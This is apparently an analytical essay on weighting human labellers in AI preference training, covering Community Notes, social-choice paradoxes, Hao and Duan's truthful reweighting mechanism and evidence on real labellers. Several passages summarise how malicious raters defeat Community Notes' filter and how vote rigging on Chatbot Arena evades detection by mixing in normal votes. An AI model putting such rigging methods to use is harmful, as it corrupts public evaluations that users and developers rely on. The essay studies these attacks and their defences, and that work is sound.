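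The fitting algorithm penalises large values, and its penalty on helpfulness (0.15 times the square) is five times its penalty on viewpoint (0.03 times the square). It therefore tends to attribute a high rating to shared viewpoint. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, and raters who are all at viewpoint 1 and have no unusual leniency give a note the top rating of 1. The algorithm has to account for the extra 0.8, and it incurs the smallest penalty by setting the note's viewpoint to 0.67 and its helpfulness to only 0.13. The note stays hidden however many such raters there are. If raters at viewpoint −1 also give it a 1, shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so helpfulness rises to about 0.8 and the note appears. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes this as rewarding agreement across positions. Two accounts that copy each other defeated Dawid and Skene's method, but here they would look like two people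 on the same side.

The raters' own scores depend on these decisions. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that a rater who marked a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the algorithm classifies it as not helpful. According to *contributor scores*, a page of the Community Notes documentation, raters get more weight if they are good at spotting what people with different viewpoints will find helpful. For newer notes, a rating normally counts towards a rater's score only if the rater gave it before the note's first verdict. This stops raters from earning credit by copying a known result, although they can still try to guess it.

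The verdict stands in for a verified outcome, but the raters themselves produce it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some raters act in bad faith. They ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. The bad raters behaved normally except that they marked down notes good enough to publish. When there were few bad raters, the system's filter removed most of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, the filter stopped working and the system published only unhelpful notes.

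Truong and colleagues explain that the bad raters had shifted the consensus, so the filter no longer identified them as departing from it. This took only about an eighth of the raters, compared with a majority in Hao and Duan's proof about EM, presumably because a few low ratings can keep a note from clearing the high threshold. Honest raters who liked the note then appear to be mistaken. The live system may hold out longer because, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) points out, X has further defences, including one that detects groups of users who rate the same notes.

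Requiring agreement across viewpoints also leaves most questions undecided. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes on X became public between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In their simulations with honest raters, the algorithm always hid more than 40% of the helpful notes when ratings were as sparse as they are on X, but only about 1% when every rater rated every note. A developer who copied this method for preference labels would need many ratings per pair, but most datasets have only a few.

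The algorithm is also limited by its single scale of viewpoints. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses just one scale to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as its data grow. If people also disagree by age or religion, for example, the algorithm has no term for that disagreement, and those in the minority could look like poor judges.

### When people disagree about values

Someone who prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one has made no obvious mistake, even if everyone else prefers the gentle one, whereas a rater of a Community Note or a driver in a traffic jam can be wrong. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, standard training methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one underlying truth, and treat labellers as interchangeable. Reweighting treats labellers differently but still assumes one underlying truth, so it disadvantages people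 with minority preferences more than standard training does.

Suppose three of five labellers always prefer gentle answers, two always prefer blunt ones, and the recorded outcome is the gentle answer because most customers prefer it. With equal weights, the training label for the gentle answer is 0.6, and the model is trained to reflect the divided opinion. Under Hao and Duan's update with 100 planned rounds, the two dissenters end up with about two millionths of the total weight, and the label is practically 1. If they had instead predicted the customers' choice, they would have kept their weight, but the label would have been 1 from the start.

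In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for consulting many people, two of which conflict here. One is that a group can be better than an individual at finding out facts, which political theorists call epistemic democracy. If 11 people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 such people is right 98% of the time. On this view unequal weights make sense, because the group is right most often when it gives a member who is right 90% of the time about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

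The other reason is fairness. When people want different things, a vote lets them settle on something they can all accept, and nobody's vote is more accurate than anyone else's. The usual requirement is then anonymity, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues note that anonymity rules out weighted voting. They leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI training, since some labellers are more experienced than others and some copy each other.

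A population's preference depends on the rule used to count the votes, so a developer doesn't avoid the issue by defining the correct answer as whatever the population prefers. Conitzer and colleagues give this example of 23 voters who rank three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

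The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins.

Suppose a labeller says that A is better than B. He is right by direct majority, 12 to 11, but wrong by the Borda ranking. His weight would rise or fall depending on a choice of rule that has nothing to do with his judgement. This choice comes up in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, ordinary training on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda scores. Many developers first reduce each pair to the majority's choice,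 and training then ranks responses by how many of these majority votes they win, which would leave all three options in the example tied.

The Borda ranking even depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so A wins. The language model then produces a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and everyone ranks it just below B. B now averages 1.4 points and A 1.2, so B wins. Language models often produce near-copies, so a labeller could lose weight because of a paraphrase that nobody ranks first.

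### The best labeller as the benchmark

A system that keeps regret low tends to give the best single labeller nearly all the influence, as in the earlier worked example. Hao and Duan likewise describe their aim as giving the most accurate worker the largest weight and discarding inaccurate ones.

Relying on the single best labeller is fine for traffic reports, but for values it amounts to dictatorship. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that a few reasonable-looking requirements on a voting rule leave dictatorship as the only possibility, and theorists have generally responded by giving up one of the requirements. The comparison is not exact, because Arrow's dictator decides whatever he wants, whereas the best labeller keeps his weight only while he matches the outcomes. If customers provide the outcomes, he is closer to their spokesman, though he can speak for only one side of a divided public.

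The benchmark can be poor even for accuracy. Suppose 60% of customers prefer gentle answers, and each outcome is the preference of one random customer. One labeller always reports 1 for the gentle answer, and the other always reports 0. The first has an average loss of 0.40 and the second 0.60, so the system shifts all its weight to the first and loses 0.40 per round. Its regret is low, even though equal weights would have lost only 0.25 and a fixed 60–40 mixture 0.24.

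A developer could therefore measure regret against the best fixed mixture of labellers, which is a fairer benchmark. Standard online learning methods achieve this with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. They charge each labeller $2(\bar p-o)\,p_i$ instead of his squared error, to measure how his report affects the error of the combined one. But this charge is linear in his report, so it rewards extreme reports and removes the incentive for truthfulness that the squared error provided. If the combined report is 0.5 and he believes 0.6, he expects a charge of −0.12 for reporting his belief and −0.20 for reporting 1, ignoring his own small effect on the average.

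### Sorting facts from values

Many labels have right answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a date is correct. A labeller who prefers a confident falsehood because it reads well has made a mistake, and giving his label equal weight doesn't help the people who will use the model. Treating every disagreement as a clash of values would protect careless labels as well as those based on conviction.

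Some labelling errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If a labeller sees the same pair twice and chooses differently, at least one of his labels misstates his preference, whatever that preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues used this general kind of inconsistency to find unreliable labellers. The test is useful against noise, but a strategic or malicious labeller can pass it by giving the same false label both times.

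The natural compromise is to reweight labellers on prompts with checkable answers and count them equally on the rest. For those other prompts, Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking a jury to rank each set of responses and combining the rankings by a voting rule that the developer has chosen openly. Accuracy on facts would then earn a labeller more say only about facts. This seems right to the extent that judgments of fact can be separated from other judgments, but a single comparison often involves both. One answer about a medicine may be more accurate and the other more considerate, and a labeller's choice between them doesn't show which difference he responded to.

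Somebody also has to decide which prompts are factual and which are contested, and that person has a good deal of power. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse the ability to correct feedback by removing opinions they find inconvenient. Treating a contested question as factual would have that effect, because reweighting would then silence one side and the result would count as an improvement in accuracy. Filtering out inconsistent labellers, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, also changes some majority verdicts. Those changes may be corrections or losses, depending on why the labellers were inconsistent. Developers can at least publish the verdicts with and without reweighting, so that outsiders can see which ones depend on it.

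## Simulations, fine-tuning tests and evidence about real labellers

The truthfulness theorems predict how people will respond to a weighting rule. Freeman and colleagues, and Hao and Duan, tested their rules on old forecasts, simulated beliefs and sensor readings, so nobody in their experiments could respond to the rule. The experiments therefore show how well the rules find accurate labellers in a given set of reports, and evidence about how labellers behave has to come from elsewhere.

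### Football forecasts

In 2020 Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which users gave each team's probability of winning American football games. The data covered two seasons, each with 267 games and more than 15,000 participants. The regret theorems require labellers who stay throughout, but only about 2% of participants forecast every game, 302 in the first season and 375 in the second. For each group size, the researchers drew ten random groups from the people who forecast every game and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group.

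The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the linear update when both received the same forecasts. Hedge did better than either, as expected in theory for quadratic loss. When the system could consult only one forecaster per game, the truthful algorithm WSU-UX did slightly worse than EXP3. The researchers also tried ELF-X, a forerunner of FPL-ELF that holds a lottery for each past game and follows the forecaster who has won the most lotteries. It is truthful for forward-looking forecasters, but its regret was higher, especially when there were many forecasters. Freeman and colleagues would choose the Weighted-Score Update even for forward-looking forecasters, because the forecasters in their examples gained so little by lying.

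The forecasters had competed for places on a public leaderboard, which can itself reward exaggeration, and they did not know about the weights that the researchers later gave them. If Hedge had been in use during the season, they might have submitted worse forecasts. Freeman and colleagues make the same point about the linear update.

Another simulation had 50 forecasters and 2,500 rounds. The event had a 40% chance in each round of the first half and 60% in the second. A third of the forecasters drew their beliefs at random between 0 and 0.7, a third between 0.3 and 1, and the rest between 0 and 1. Every algorithm that averaged the reports had negative regret, meaning it beat the best single forecaster. The low and high forecasters erred in opposite directions, so their average stayed near 0.5. A report of 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, while even the forecasters in the better groups can expect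 to lose about 0.31.

### Simulated labellers

By contrast, averaging performed poorly in Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations. They first simulated 5 labellers over 100 rounds of 50 prompts each, and the weights their mechanism assigned came to reflect the labellers' accuracy. In a second simulation, with 100 labellers, the mechanism's average regret fell towards zero as the number of rounds grew, while the regret from using the average or the median did not. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, but the results cover only weights and regret, not the quality of the summaries.

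Hao and Duan's description of their data can't be complete. They write that they drew both the beliefs, which lie between 0 and 1, and the outcomes at random. If the beliefs were uniform and unrelated to the outcomes, each labeller's expected loss would be 1/3 per prompt, while the expected loss of the average of 100 reports would be only about 0.25. Plain averaging would then have negative regret, as in Freeman and colleagues' simulation, but Hao and Duan report that its regret was always positive. Some labellers' beliefs must therefore have been related to the outcomes, and the size of the mechanism's advantage depends on how closely.

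Hao and Duan (2026) simulated five labellers who judged 20 prompts in each of 500 rounds, and fixed the distance between each labeller's belief and the outcome. The expected losses below follow from those distances.

| Labeller | Distance from the outcome | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.49 |
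| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.64 |

The first labeller's share of the weight rose above 0.9. With the recommended step size, the share should pass 0.9 after about 190 rounds. The mechanism's total regret should then be about 17, compared with its proved bound of 60 and a regret of 139 under equal weights.

This simulation is close to an ideal case for reweighting. One labeller knows nearly everything, another knows nothing, and the other three lean towards the wrong answer on every prompt. Their errors add up instead of cancelling, so the average does badly. A developer who had screened his labellers would be very unlucky to find three out of five reliably wrong, and if he did, he could reverse their answers. We can learn little from the simulation about a workforce in which everyone is right between 70% and 80% of the time.

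With limited feedback, the first labeller's chance of selection came close to 0.8 after 2,500 rounds. It wasn't higher partly because learning was slow, and partly because Hao and Duan recommend a minimum weight of 0.043 for this case. With the four other labellers at that minimum, the best labeller's chance can't exceed 0.85. The 2,500 rounds used as many reports as the 500 rounds with all five labellers, but needed five times as many verified outcomes.

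To compare their rule with other methods, Hao and Duan raised the number of labellers to 50 and gave Hedge the same step size as their own rule. They report that Hedge's average regret stayed above zero and did not fall with more rounds. This is hard to explain if labellers misreport to gain weight. For 500 rounds the step size is about 0.083, so a labeller who wants weight would exaggerate by at most 0.008, and by much less when the system averages the labeller's loss over 20 prompts. The constant bound for exponential weights then limits Hedge's average regret against the reports to about 0.09 per round. Both this limit and the exaggeration shrink as the number of rounds grows. Either the simulated misreports, which Hao and Duan don't say how they generated, were much larger than the ones that gain weight, or something else went wrong with Hedge.

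### The GPT-2 test

Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. They used recordings of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions on four channels. The labellers were radio devices, each of which used the signal it received to estimate the probability that the channel was busy. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, in the order the radios recorded them. In every round, they combined the devices' reports into labels and trained the model on them by direct preference optimization. To reduce the computation needed, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.24% of the model's size.

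Hao and Duan compared their mechanism with Hedge, EM, the median, a Bayesian method that estimates each labeller's accuracy, and weighted majority voting. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) proposed the voting method for combining the answers of several language models. Hao and Duan's mechanism had the highest win-rate under both full and limited feedback and for all four sizes of GPT-2. The median came second.

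The win-rate is an odd measure, however. It is the share of test prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. It ignores every prompt that the original got right and the fine-tuned model now gets wrong, although these count just as much towards accuracy:

$$\text{new accuracy}=\text{old accuracy}+\text{win-rate}-\text{share of right answers spoiled}.$$

Suppose the original model gets 60 prompts out of 100 right.

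| Fine-tuned model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Win-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 25 | 0 | 25% | 85% |
| Careless | 30 | 25 | 30% | 65% |
| Reverses every answer | 40 | 60 | 40% | 40% |

With only two possible answers, a model that always contradicts the original gets the highest possible win-rate. Hao and Duan also write that training with EM or Hedge left the model worse than the original GPT-2. The win-rate can't show this, because the original scores zero against itself and no model can score lower. The mechanism may well have produced the most accurate model too, but checking this would require the models' accuracy on all 5,000 test prompts.

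A second problem is where the misreports came from. Radio devices have no interest in gaining weight, so any strategic misreports must be ones that Hao and Duan added. For 5 labellers and 20 rounds, their formula gives a step size of 0.267. If Hedge used the same rate, a labeller who believed 0.8 would report at most about 0.826. When the system averages losses over 20,000 prompts with independent outcomes, his best exaggeration is about a millionth. (Neighbouring recordings are probably correlated, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between.)

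At this rate, Hedge and the linear update also weight the same reports almost identically. If two labellers lose 0.05 and 0.25 per round, the better one has 75% of their combined weight after 20 rounds under the linear update and 74% under Hedge. So the weights can't explain a large difference between the two finished models. Presumably, Hao and Duan gave honest reports to their own mechanism and heavily distorted ones to Hedge. In that case, the experiment shows that honest labels train a better model than false ones, but it assumes that their mechanism gets honest labels.

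They also attribute the poor results of the voting and Bayesian methods to a failure to filter out misreports. But if a method gives more weight to labellers who are right more often, a labeller who wants weight does best by choosing the answer he thinks more likely, which is also the honest choice. Liu and Etesami don't consider strategic labellers. They aim to beat the best single expert by finding a committee whose majority vote is more accurate.

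In the limited-feedback version of the test, 20 rounds are also too few for the mechanism to learn much. With 5 labellers, the recommended minimum weight is 0.48. If one labeller is perfect and the other four always answer 0.5, the perfect labeller's chance of selection after 20 rounds is only about 21%, compared with 20% for a random choice. Reweighting is therefore very unlikely to explain the mechanism's lead over the alternatives with 5 labellers. The formula gives a minimum weight of 1.08 with 15 labellers and 1.52 with 25, although the weight has to be below 1. Hao and Duan report results for 15 and 25 labellers, so they must have used other settings.

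A fairer experiment would train on each labeller's best report under each rule. It would also run all the rules on identical honest reports, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the incentives.

### How consistent preference labellers are

Studies of real labellers show a lot of ordinary disagreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.43 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35), which fits the idea that accuracy is easier to define for some subjects than for others.

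The same paper wrongly treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels can do. This error matters for any system that compares reports with single human choices. A model that always picks the more popular response matches a random labeller at least as often as two labellers agree with each other. For example, if 80% of experts prefer A, two of them agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a random expert 80% of the time.

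Agreement between human annotators varies across studies. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.2% of items and all three differed on 8.3%, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time. *SocialArena* describes this agreement as highly consistent because it is well above what uniform guessing would produce. But careless labellers could also exceed that level if they all favoured the same label.

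Different tastes may explain why people disagree with each other, but it is harder to explain in this way why one person disagrees with himself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 people to repeat their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first called one response only slightly better, and in about 74% of the rest. Because the weak preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

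As a rough model, suppose a person has a settled preference and expresses it with probability $c$ each time he is asked. He gives the same answer twice with probability $c^2+(1-c)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $c$ is 0.8. One label in five would then go against his settled preference. The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, a developer who used one customer's single choice as the verified outcome could face an error rate of about 20%, and Hao and Duan's bound for noisy outcomes is already useless at 12.5%.

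All of these labellers may have been honest. The strategic shading that the theory predicts under Hedge is usually a few hundredths at most, which would be very hard to see amid this much noise.

### Workers who lie and voters who cheat

The evidence of deliberate dishonesty concerns things other than weight. On false screening answers, Hao and Duan cite *Lie for a Dime*, a 2017 paper by Chandler and Paolacci about workers who apply to take part in studies. According to its subtitle, "most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors". Both can be true when a study looks for a rare kind of person. Suppose 20 workers out of 1,000 own a particular device, and 5% of the others falsely claim to. The study admits 20 real owners and 49 impostors, so 71% of its participants lied, although 95% of the workers answered honestly.

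The same thing could happen when a developer recruits labellers with unusual expertise, such as doctors or speakers of a small language. Most people who pass an unchecked screening question might not have the expertise. Once hired, they would be noisy labellers rather than strategic ones, and reweighting could identify them if some prompts had checkable answers.

Developers and researchers also lose data to carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (about 16%) because the answers were incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check, or their behaviour looked abnormal. These categories mix haste with possible dishonesty, so the 16% is a poor estimate of how many people meant to deceive.

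Public rankings of language models give developers, and people who favour a particular model, a stronger motive to cheat. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found the rankings susceptible to malicious voting. The researchers told the site's operators in August 2024 and helped them develop defences. They ran all their attacks in a controlled environment, so the study doesn't measure how often people had cast malicious votes on the real site.

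*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested several defences. One looked for users who kept casting the same vote, which works against a crude attacker but not one who varies his votes. Another tried to identify malicious users from their voting, but its accuracy fell to 20% when the simulated attacker mixed in some normal votes, and he kept more than 85% of his gain in rank. A third filtered out votes that looked anomalous given the models' past results against each other. This weakened the attack, but the favoured model still rose by more than six places. Chatbot Arena may have better defences by now.

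Chatbot Arena has no verified outcomes, so its operators have to infer dishonesty from patterns in the votes. A filter based on past results can remove honest voters with unusual opinions, as can NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3-Preference. The attacker cares about the ranking rather than his own influence, so he resembles the labeller who wants to change the finished model.

### Weight as a motive, and what developers do

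None of these studies shows a paid preference labeller misreporting to increase the weight given to their labels. The people who lied on screening questions wanted access to work, and a dishonest voter on Chatbot Arena would want a better rank for his model. A closer parallel is the Kaggle winner who admitted to skewing his basketball forecasts, but he wanted a prize that only the top forecasters could win.

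A labeller has a motive to answer strategically only if he knows that he has a weight, understands roughly how his answers change it, and cares about having more. Someone who earns a flat fee per comparison and never sees his weight meets none of these conditions. Publishing the weights or tying pay to them would create the motive that the truthful mechanism then has to control. If the developer keeps the weights secret, he may get more honest answers from an untruthful rule than the theory suggests.

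Published accounts of how developers handle unreliable labellers describe simpler methods, such as OpenAI's screening test and NVIDIA's disagreement filters. When NVIDIA removed labellers' work from HelpSteer2, it in effect set their weight to zero, but it judged them by their agreement with others, not by a verified outcome. Community Notes keeps adjusting its raters' weights, also without an outside check. In 2024, Hao and Duan believed that they were the first to study online reweighting of strategic labellers for fine-tuning. Their two papers test it only in simulations and on the radio data.

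An experiment on real labellers would be fairly cheap. A developer could tell one group that Hedge sets their pay and another that the linear update does, then compare the two groups' reports on prompts with checkable answers. Hedge should shift reports by at most 0.026 for a belief of 0.8 at the step size in the GPT-2 test. If honest reports on similar prompts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the developer would need about 930 independent reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. A much larger shift would mean that labellers respond to something other than their expected weight.
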